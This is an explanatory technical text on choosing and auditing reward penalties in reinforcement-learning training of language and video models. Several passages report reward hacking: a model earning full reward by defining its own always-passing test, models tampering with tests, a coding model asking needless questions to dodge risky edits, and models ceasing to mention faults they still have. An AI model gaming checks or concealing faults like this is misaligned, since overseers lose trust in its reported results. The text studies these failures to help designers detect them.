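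The drop on AIME 2025 is weak evidence because it amounts to about half a problem out of 30, averaged over 16 attempts. The same method also scores 26.5 per cent on this benchmark in the main results, which is higher than any score in the sweep. The gap between the two sets of results is almost as large as the drop.

A separate experiment more strongly supports protecting hard problems. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was 26.5 per cent with the adjustment for the share of right answers and 21.9 per cent without it, while accuracy on MATH500 hardly changed.

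Length penalties can also hurt accuracy on easy problems rather than hard ones. When Peng and colleagues trained with GRPO and a simple linear length penalty, accuracy on the school arithmetic in GSM8K fell from 81.2 to 76.1 per cent, while accuracy on the harder AIME 2025 rose from 21.9 to 23.3 per cent. This is consistent with the effect of group normalisation, which makes length penalties harshest when every answer in a group is right, as happens more often on easy problems.

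Li and colleagues found a more extreme case when they tested an older method by Arora and Zanette. Raising its weight from 0.01 to 0.2 left accuracy on AIME 2024 at about 41 per cent but lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 76.0 to 60.5 per cent. Ordinary GRPO scored 87.2 per cent on MATH500. The older method divides each answer's excess length by the standard deviation of lengths in the group. If that deviation is only 5 tokens on an easy problem, an answer 10 tokens over the average counts as extremely long. A designer who evaluated the weight only on AIME would have missed a loss of more than 25 points, relative to GRPO, on easier problems.

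### Comparing penalty shapes

A sweep can also compare different formulas. *AffectGPT-RL* compares several for penalizing its model's long lists of redundant emotion words. If the model predicts $n$ words and the reference has $m$, each formula leaves the reward unchanged up to $m$ words and reduces it beyond that. The table gives the share of the reward that remains when the reference has three words.

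| Words predicted | $1/(n-m+1)$ | $m/n$ | $\log m/\log n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

Over three training runs with each formula, the average scores were 67.74, 68.05 and 68.00, with standard deviations of 0.15, 0.33 and 0.10. The scores are too close to rank the formulas. The researchers preferred the second and third because the first, $1/(n-m+1)$, is the strict formula that made the reward deteriorate.

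The logarithmic formula, which the researchers describe as the mildest, can be stricter than the others when the reference is short. If the reference has one word, $\log m$ is zero, so a second predicted word removes the whole reward, while both other formulas would leave half of it. With two reference words and three predicted ones, the logarithmic formula is slightly stricter than $m/n$. A designer should therefore calculate a few values at the smallest reference lengths before training with any of these formulas.

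### Easing the penalty when accuracy falls

A fixed weight can become too strong or too weak as the policy changes. ACOER, the method that Lee and colleagues developed to prevent collapse, adjusts the weight during training. It gives a bonus for brevity only to right answers, with a weight $\alpha$ that follows the rule

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \min(0.5,\; 1.02\,\alpha_t), & \text{if accuracy has fallen by less than 0.02} \\ \max(0.01,\; 0.95\,\alpha_t), & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

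The accuracy here is a moving average, which is compared with its value 100 steps earlier. The weight starts at 0.02 and stays there for the first 200 steps. After that, each increase is 2 per cent and each decrease is 5 per cent, so one decrease undoes between two and three increases.

If the rule runs at every training step, as the formula implies, the weight can climb from 0.02 to its maximum of 0.5 in 163 steps. It would then stay there for most of a 1,200-step run unless accuracy fell. If the rule ran only once every 100 steps, the weight would still be below 0.025 at the end. Anyone who reuses the rule should therefore log the weight as well as the accuracy.

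The rule can also miss a slow decline. If accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points every 100 steps, it never falls by 2 points within the comparison window, so the weight keeps rising. After 1,000 steps, accuracy would have fallen by 15 points. Su and Cardie's method compares accuracy with a fixed reference level, so it would detect such a decline once accuracy fell below that level.

ACOER also changes what counts as short. Instead of a fixed maximum, it compares each right answer with a budget $B$ equal to 85 per cent of the recent average length of right answers, but at least 512 tokens. The bonus for an answer of length $\ell$ is $\alpha$ times

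$$\frac{\log\left(1 + 5(1 - \ell/B)\right)}{\log 6}$$

This formula is undefined for answers at least 1.2 times as long as the budget. When the 512-token minimum doesn't apply, this includes every correct answer more than about 2 per cent longer than average. A working program therefore has to limit the ratio somehow. If the bonus stops at zero, answers longer than the budget all earn the same. If it can go negative, even an average answer loses more than $\alpha$.

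The table compares ACOER with the starting model and with GRPO trained on correctness alone. It gives percentage accuracy, with average tokens in brackets.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Correctness reward only | ACOER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8 (5,553) | 88.8 (4,091) | 88.4 (2,134) |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4 (7,958) | 77.6 (6,277) | 78.1 (3,509) |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0 (13,298) | 33.3 (11,836) | 36.7 (8,922) |
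| OlympiadBench | 55.3 (9,579) | 56.2 (7,982) | 55.3 (5,177) |

ACOER roughly halved response length on most benchmarks without a clear overall loss of accuracy. The accuracy gain on AIME 2025 is only two problems out of 30. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, accuracy stayed at 97.7 per cent while response length fell from 2,814 to 603 tokens. On the hardest problems, accuracy fell from 78.4 to 74.6 per cent.

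These results come from one training run on one small model. One of the two runs with a fixed weight also avoided collapse, so a single successful run is weak evidence that the feedback rule makes training more stable. Lee and colleagues also changed the budget and the bonus formula at the same time and did not report results that isolate the rule's effect.

ACOER's use of GRPO's group normalisation is another reason to doubt how much control the rule has. When every answer in a group is right, the normalisation largely cancels $\alpha$, so lowering $\alpha$ eases the pressure mainly in groups with both right and wrong answers.

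### Holding the fault rate at a target

Often the designer knows how many faults are acceptable but not which weight will produce that rate. *Constrained training* states the goal directly. It maximises the task reward on condition that the fault rate is at most $d$:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[T(y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[F(y)] \le d$$

Here $F(y)$ is 1 if an output has the fault and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm trains the policy on $T - wF$ and regularly updates the weight:

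$$w_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\; w_k + \eta\,(f_k - d)\right)$$

$f_k$ is the measured fault rate and $\eta$ sets how fast the weight changes. Suppose the limit is $d = 4$ per cent, the weight is 0.5 and $\eta = 5$.

1. The policy has the fault in 10 per cent of outputs. The new weight is $0.5 + 5 \times (0.10 - 0.04) = 0.80$.
2. After more training, the rate is 3 per cent. The new weight is $0.80 + 5 \times (0.03 - 0.04) = 0.75$.

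The weight settles only when the fault rate matches the limit, or falls to zero if the policy stays below the limit without a penalty. In ReaLchords, setting the limit to the rate of long chords in real songs could have prevented the overcorrection.

Mathematicians call a weight of this kind a Lagrange multiplier. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained with several learned reward models, each of which stops being a good guide to quality above a certain score. Their method keeps each score within its useful range and learns the weights during training. Su and Cardie's later rule for reasoning length resembles a constraint on accuracy instead of length.

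### Why a fixed weight can miss the target

A constraint can produce fault rates that no fixed weight can. Suppose training can produce either of two policies. Policy A has an average task reward of 0.80 and a fault rate of 10 per cent, while policy B has an average task reward of 0.74 and no faults.

| Fixed weight | Total for A | Total for B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.74 | A |
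| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.74 | Equal |
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.74 | B |

The best policy changes at a penalty weight of 0.6, from A, which has faults in 10 per cent of outputs, to B, which has none. A policy that behaves like A 40 per cent of the time and like B otherwise would have a fault rate of 4 per cent and a task reward of 0.764, but no fixed weight makes this mixture better than both A and B. If the fault rate is instead constrained to 4 per cent, the weight rises while the policy is close to A and falls while it is close to B, which can keep the average fault rate near the limit.

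The jump occurs only if there is no good policy in between. If training can also reach a policy with a task reward of 0.79 and a fault rate of 4 per cent, any fixed weight between about 0.17 and 1.25 selects it. A sweep shows which case applies. If the fault rate changes gradually with the weight, a fixed weight is enough.

In constrained training, the policy takes time to respond to changes in the weight, so the weight can rise too far and then fall too far. The average fault rate may be at the limit even though the final model's rate is well above or below it. A smaller $\eta$ reduces the swings, and the designer can choose a saved version of the model by its measured fault rate.

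The measured rate is also noisy. With 256 independent outputs and a true rate of 4 per cent, it typically differs from the true rate by about 1.2 percentage points, so averaging several batches helps. If the limit is impossible to meet, the weight grows indefinitely, so it needs a maximum below the point where giving up becomes the best option. The rule works better with advantages that subtract only the group mean, because GRPO's full normalisation can cancel the weight.

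### Fitting weights to ranked examples

A designer with several penalties can choose all the weights at once from examples. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) did this in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. A language model checked each response for specific features, such as whether a refusal was judgmental. The researchers multiplied each feature by a weight and added the results to the score from a learned reward model. They fitted the weights to ranked responses so that better ones would score higher.

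For a better response $a$ and a worse response $b$, the fitting method minimises the *hinge loss*

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \left[R(a) - R(b)\right]\right)$$

The loss is zero once the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. The three outputs used earlier to calculate a first weight illustrate this: a good answer (task reward 0.7, repetition score 0.1), a padded one (0.9 and 0.5) and an empty one (0 and 0).

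The good answer leads the padded one by $0.4w - 0.2$ and the empty one by $0.7 - 0.1w$. As the weight rises from zero, the loss for the padded pair falls by 0.4 per unit, while the loss for the empty pair rises by 0.1. The padded pair reaches the required lead at $w = 3$, and raising the weight further only increases the total loss. The fitted weight is therefore 3, well inside the range of 0.5 to 7 found earlier.

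The fitted weight depends on the examples and the required lead. Without the empty output among the examples, every weight from 3 upwards would give zero loss, including weights that make the empty output score highest. If the required lead were 0.3 points instead of 1, any weight between 1.25 and 4 would give zero loss. Fitting compares total rewards, so it can't account for how group normalisation later affects the weights.

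### When each method is worth its cost

A sweep is usually the best choice for one penalty on a small model because it shows the whole trade-off between faults and task score. Doubling one weight at a time, as in the GAPT study, can show that the results are sensitive to a weight, but it can't show a plateau. A full sweep of four penalties with five values each would need 625 runs. Fitting the weights to ranked examples takes much less compute because it requires no training runs of the policy. The designer can start from the fitted weights and then sweep a single factor that multiplies all the penalties.

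Feedback is most useful when the right strength changes during training or when the model is too expensive to train repeatedly. It still requires tuning. ACOER, for example, replaces one fixed weight with twelve settings. Constrained training is easier to justify when the designer knows what fault rate is acceptable and can measure it reliably. If the designer only wants outputs to be somewhat shorter, there is no natural limit to enforce, and a sweep gives more useful information.

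## Checking whether the penalty has caused a new failure

A lower fault rate after training shows only that the policy produces less of the fault the rule measures. The policy may have switched to another fault that the rule doesn't cover. A designer should check for a new fault of this kind before accepting a penalty weight.

### The argument that another fault will follow

If a designer penalises the behaviour an optimiser ranks highest, the next best option may be the most similar behaviour that escapes the penalty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, called this problem the nearest unblocked strategy, and an Arbital article of the same name sets out the argument.

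The article describes a hypothetical AI that maximises human happiness and plans to give people heroin. Its programmers penalise that, so it plans to use cocaine instead. They penalise every known drug, and it starts looking for a new one. Later it considers paying people to administer heroin. Each fix works until the system becomes capable enough to find another option.

The same can happen with padding. In this example the task reward favours longer answers, and the penalty term measures repeated phrases.

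| Output | Task reward | Repetition score | Total at $w = 1$ | Total at $w = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Padded with a repeated sentence | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.40 | −4.10 |
| Padded with paraphrases | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The penalty keeps the repeated sentence from scoring highest, but the paraphrases score highest at every weight because the rule doesn't penalize them. The designer has to change the rule or the task reward.

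The Arbital article gives three preconditions for the problem. The system must be searching for high-scoring options, the range of options must be too complicated to list, and the designer must lack an exact definition of what is valuable. In noughts and crosses, a designer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square is equivalent, but nobody can check every possible paraphrase.

The argument also assumes that the task reward still favours some fault. If padding earned nothing in the example, the paraphrased answer would score 0.70 and the policy would have no incentive to produce it. A broader penalty can also remove the incentive if it covers all padding, not just repeated padding. The algorithm can reinforce a substitute only after the policy produces it during training, so a substitute may appear in a larger model but not in a small one.

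Substitution is a risk to check for, but it doesn't always happen. In ReaLchords, the silence penalty removed most of the silence, and the rate of long chords rose by less than half a percentage point. The penalty for invalid process models also prevented the template that appeared without it.

In a comment on the article, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agrees with the basic argument but doubts that anyone will build systems that maximise a goal with ad hoc penalties for bad solutions, because the approach looks "totally doomed". He was discussing the safety of advanced AI, where one missed fault could be disastrous. Language model developers now use rewards of this form for narrower purposes, where they can usually find a missed fault and retrain.

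### Which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives an exact result about when reward shaping, which adds rewards to help an agent learn faster, is safe. In one case of careless shaping, an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward again on every lap.

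The theorem says that an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state before action $a$, $s'$ is the state after it and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The *potential* $\Phi$ can be any function that gives each state a number. For the bicycle, it could be closeness to the goal. Without discounting, a full loop then earns nothing, because riding away loses exactly what riding closer earned.

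For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the output so far, and the action is the next token. If $\gamma = 1$ and the potential is zero once the output has ended, the added rewards for a whole output sum to

$$\sum_t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = -\Phi(\text{prompt})$$

When the added rewards are summed over an output, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The sum is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it can't change which output is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, without knowing more about the task, the designer can't rule out that any other added reward will make a worse policy optimal.

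A repetition penalty does not have this form. The rule by Yeo and colleagues, for example, subtracts 0.05 for each repeated token. A version that satisfied the theorem would use a potential of −0.05 times the number of repeated tokens so far. The policy would lose 2 points while writing a 40-token repeat, then get them back with the end-of-sequence token. The real penalty never returns the points, so it lowers the total reward for repetitive outputs and can change which output is best. This is intended, because the task reward alone ranks some repetitive outputs too high. Penalties for silence and length work the same way, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover them either.

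Potential-based rewards suit a different problem, where the task reward already ranks outputs correctly but gives too little feedback during generation. Even then, they don't help in GRPO's usual form, because they add the same constant to every rollout in a group and subtracting the group mean removes it.

### Avoided edits and motionless videos

In one documented case of substitution in a commercial product, Cursor's programming model Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues did want it to ask about ambiguous requests, but under their reward, asking remained better than a risky edit no matter how many questions the model had already asked. For example, if a risky edit earns −0.1 on average and a question earns 0, even a tenth question scores higher than the edit. The account is first-hand and the explanation is plausible, but it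 describes one product and includes no control run.

Penalising the content of a model's written reasoning can have a similar effect, because the model may stop mentioning a fault that it still has.

Video models provide better-controlled evidence. *Stream4D* (Ban, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained three models that generate video in successive chunks. One part of the reward multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, smoothness, falls when movement is jerky. The second, rigidity, falls when neighbouring points move at very different velocities, as they do when an object seems to tear or melt. A completely still video scores 1 on both.

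The third number is a gate that depends on the amount of movement, $m$:

$$g(m) = \exp\left(-\frac{(m - 0.020)^2}{2 \times 0.010^2}\right)$$

The target movement of 0.020 is the median for videos from the untrained model. The gate is 1 at the target and about 0.14 for a still video or one with twice the target movement.

The researchers retrained each model with other versions of this motion reward. A vision-language model that played no part in training then scored how well the videos preserved object movement. It also compared pairs of videos, one from the trained model and one from the untrained model, and chose the more consistent one. A video that had lost its movement could not win. Each cell gives the movement score followed by the percentage of consistency wins.

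| Motion reward | Self-Forcing | Causal-Forcing | LongLive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate × smoothness × rigidity | 0.83 / 82 | 0.77 / 74 | 0.71 / 74 |
| Smoothness × rigidity, no gate | 0.41 / 36 | 0.40 / 31 | 0.70 / 74 |
| Amount of movement × smoothness × rigidity | 0.92 / 71 | 0.58 / 62 | 0.88 / 59 |
| Gate alone | 0.80 / 76 | 0.62 / 58 | 0.98 / 64 |
| Gate + smoothness + rigidity | 0.75 / 76 | 0.53 / 44 | 1.00 / 31 |

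Without the gate, the movement score roughly halved on two models but hardly changed on LongLive. Rewarding movement in proportion to its amount increased movement on Self-Forcing and LongLive but reduced consistency. Adding the three numbers did the most damage on LongLive, probably because a video could earn the gate's reward with poor-quality movement. The table has one result per setting, so small differences mean little, but the halved scores are strong evidence that a penalty on bad movement can remove movement altogether.

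Two earlier methods, World-R1 and VideoGPA, also reduced movement, but the cause was their main reward. Both methods reconstruct each video as a rigid three-dimensional scene and count any object movement as an error. Ban and colleagues instead used a reconstruction that allows objects to move. Videos with less movement were still slightly easier to reconstruct, so the team added the motion reward.

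Sometimes correcting the main objective fixes the new failure without adding another term. *CoRe*, a video-training method unrelated to the query-rewriting system of the same name, first pushed generated videos towards a fixed reward-model score of 0.9. Real and generated videos both scored about 0.55, so the target was out of reach and training kept pushing scores up. The share of videos with substantial movement fell from 68.1 to 56.9 per cent. The researchers then compared each generated video with a real one for the same prompt and stopped pushing its score up whenever it scored at least as high. The share with substantial movement rose to 69.4 per cent, although image quality still fell by 2.1 points.

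*Reward-Forcing* (2026) describes a similar correction, which applies an image-quality reward only to the last frame. Applying it to randomly chosen frames instead reduced the amount of movement by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to the reward model, which scores single images and can't assess movement between them. Other developers include motion in the reward from the start. For example, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) gives a motion-tracking term a weight of 0.7 and a prompt-matching term a weight of 1.5.

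### How much protection a KL penalty gives

A KL penalty needs no list of faults, so it seems a natural defence against unexpected ones. Its protection depends on how often the reference model produces the fault and on how much reward the fault earns. The policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

If a faulty output scores $\Delta$ higher than a good one, training to this optimum multiplies the odds of the fault by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model shows a fault in 1 per cent of outputs and the fault adds 0.2 points to the reward. The best policy then shows it in about 7 per cent of outputs at $\beta = 0.1$, about 36 per cent at $\beta = 0.05$, and practically all at $\beta = 0.01$.

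In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a KL penalty on a programming task with a known loophole. The model could earn full reward by defining its own test function that always passed. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and measured how often it exploited this loophole while giving a wrong solution.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Exploited the loophole (%) |
|---|---|---|
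| Before training | 38.0 | 0 |
| GRPO | 45.4 | 49.8 |
| GRPO with KL penalty, weight 0.05 | 40.7 | 0 |
| GRPO with KL penalty under a different prompt | 44.2 | 0.2 |

The ordinary KL penalty stopped the exploit but seems to have removed more than half of the accuracy gain. The size of this loss is uncertain, because the reported spread for GRPO alone is ±6.3 points. The last row shows the researchers' own method. They trained the model under a prompt that cast it as a programmer, but applied the KL penalty to its answers without that prompt. This left the policy more room to improve at programming.

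In the experiments by Damani and colleagues, where the model could also tamper with its tests, KL weights of 0.001 and 0.01 made almost no difference. The tasks differ, but both results fit the formula's prediction that a weak KL penalty does little to stop a fault that raises the reward. Even a weight of 0.05 may be too weak. Under the formula, an exploit that gains 1 point still outweighs the penalty unless the reference model produces it less than about once in 500 million outputs. The penalty may have worked by keeping the exploit too rare to appear during training, in which case it could still appear in a longer run.

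KL penalties also give limited protection against a loss of variety. If a length rule gives one style of correct answer an advantage of 0.05 points and $\beta = 0.01$, the formula multiplies that style's odds by $e^5$, or about 148. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that even with equal rewards, a weak KL penalty tends to define an optimum that concentrates on few outputs. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), the KL term in GRPO limits drift from the reference model but doesn't stop the policy from settling on one kind of high-scoring answer. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that if the network can't represent the ideal policy, the range of valid outputs narrows further as $\beta$ shrinks. These are theoretical arguments, so a designer should still measure variety directly.

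Gradient regularisation is an alternative to a KL penalty that steers training towards solutions where small changes to the parameters have little effect on the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that gradient regularisation did better than a KL penalty in several experiments, including one where the policy might otherwise have focused too much on answer format.

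### Why an entropy bonus is hard to set

An entropy bonus directly encourages variety, but it doesn't distinguish useful alternatives from nonsense. *TRE* (2026) points out that a language model chooses from about 150,000 tokens, most of them wrong at any point, and that the risk of choosing a wrong one grows with the length of the output. If the bonus moves 0.1 per cent of the probability to invalid tokens at every step, about 3 per cent of 32-token outputs contain at least one, compared with 40 per cent of 512-token outputs. In the experiments, even the weakest bonus no longer helped when the limit on output length was raised from 32 tokens to 512.

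The usable range of coefficients can be narrow. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a coefficient of 0.001 kept training stable, while 0.005 made the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter model explode by step 40. The best setting also depends on the task. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025), an entropy bonus improved results on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown but lowered them on MATH500, perhaps because the puzzle has a wider variety of correct solutions. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) notes that ordinary entropy bonuses bring little gain in language models, and proposes one that considers fewer tokens and adjusts its strength automatically.

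Neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus can therefore replace measuring specific faults.

### Measuring the nearest faults

The audit starts with a list of behaviours the model could easily substitute for the penalised fault. To build the list, the designer can take a faulty output and look for small changes that would avoid the penalty while keeping most of the task reward.

| Penalised fault | Substitutes to measure |
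|---|---|
| Repeated phrases | Paraphrased padding, missing steps, very short outputs |
| Silence | Overlong notes, filler speech, talking over the user |
| Early endings | Padding, outputs that reach the length limit |
| Long outputs | Quick guesses, skipped checks |
| Wrong answers or risky edits | Refusals, needless questions, invalid tool calls |
| Jerky video | Too little movement |

Plotting the penalised quantity around its threshold also helps. If a rule allows chords of up to 32 frames and many chords now last 31 or 32, the policy has probably learned to stay just within the limit without becoming more musical.

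The next step is to compare each fault rate with the rate in real data. A higher rate may mean that the penalty is too weak, while a much lower one, as with long chords in ReaLchords, suggests overcorrection. Rare faults need large samples. If a fault occurs in 0.7 per cent of real examples, a sample of 300 outputs from a model with the same fault rate would contain none about 12 per cent of the time. With 1,000 outputs, that chance is below 0.1 per cent. If no real data exist, the starting model's outputs can be the reference, as in *Stream4D*, but then any fault of that model becomes part of the target.

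### Using measures outside the reward

A rising reward can hide a new fault. In the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. He also found that a ranking of models based on 36 test examples changed when he used 500.

The outside measure has to assess a different property, not just use different software. In *Stream4D*, removing the whole motion reward nearly stopped the movement on Self-Forcing but raised the reconstruction score from 20.3 to 24.4 decibels. The score from a second reconstruction model, with a different design and training data, also rose, from 17.2 to 19.4. Both scores measured how easily the scene could be reconstructed, and a still scene is easier to reconstruct.

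Automatic judges need checking too. Five people compared videos from the trained and untrained LongLive models on 50 prompts. They found the trained model's movement more natural in 43 per cent of comparisons, while the automatic judge chose it in 63 per cent. With only 50 comparisons, the human result is compatible with no real difference between the models, but it doesn't support the improvement the judge measured.

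A measure that covers only some outputs can mislead in the same way as the harmony score that left out silent frames. Cursor, for example, tracks how often Composer's edits remain in the user's code. That rate can rise when the model attempts only safe edits, so it should be read alongside the share of responses that contain an edit.

The audit should also measure the variety of the model's outputs, and it should take measurements at several points during training. *SMART* (2025) describes a piano model trained with GRPO on automatic ratings of how pleasant its music sounded. Its average rating improved in a preliminary test with 14 listeners, but too much training sharply reduced the variety of its music. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), training a video model on one learned reward improved performance at first, then gradually made it worse, so a single measurement at the end would not show that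 an earlier version was better.

### Reading samples and retraining without the penalty

Measurements cover only the faults that someone thought of, so the designer also has to read, watch or listen to complete outputs. Fifty random outputs give about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that occurs in 6 per cent of them. Random samples show how common a fault is, but outputs with the highest rewards, or just inside a penalty threshold, are worth adding because they are more likely to reveal what the policy is exploiting. Comparing outputs from before and after training on the same prompts, without knowing which is which, makes the designer less likely to see an improvement just because they expect one.

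To test whether the penalty caused a change, the designer can retrain with its weight at zero or use the zero-weight runs from a sweep. These runs should still log the penalty term. If a substitute fault is common only in the runs with the penalty, the penalty probably caused it. If the fault appears in both sets of runs, the task reward or the starting model is a more likely cause.

When a reward includes several penalties, removing one at a time tests whether each is still needed alongside the others. The result can differ between models. Ban and colleagues removed a reward for the appearance of individual frames, then used a learned video-quality model to compare the trained model's videos with the untrained model's. On Self-Forcing, the trained model's videos won 66.6 per cent of comparisons, almost the same as the 66.2 per cent before the removal. On LongLive, the figure fell from 84.4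 to 69.4 per cent. A designer who had tested only Self-Forcing might have removed a useful part of the reward.

### Keeping, weakening or removing the penalty

A penalty is worth keeping if the fault returns at a harmful rate without it, and if runs with the penalty do at least as well on the outside measures as runs without it. Substitute faults should also stay near their natural rates. A small increase in one of them can be acceptable if users would mind it less than the original fault, but the designer should judge this from samples, not from the total reward.

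The designer should weaken the penalty if the fault has become much rarer than in real data, or if the penalty lowers quality without causing a clear substitute fault. Lowering the weight is the simplest option. If the rule also penalises ordinary outputs, adding a tolerance is better, because a lower weight would still discourage them.

The designer should remove the penalty if the fault stays equally rare without it and quality is the same or better, or if every weight strong enough to stop the fault causes a worse fault. In the second case, the original fault still needs a remedy, such as a task reward that no longer favours it or a rule that covers both faults. A penalty that never applied to a rollout had no effect on training, so it can stay as a safeguard. The designer should repeat the audit whenever the starting model, the task reward or the training algorithm changes.
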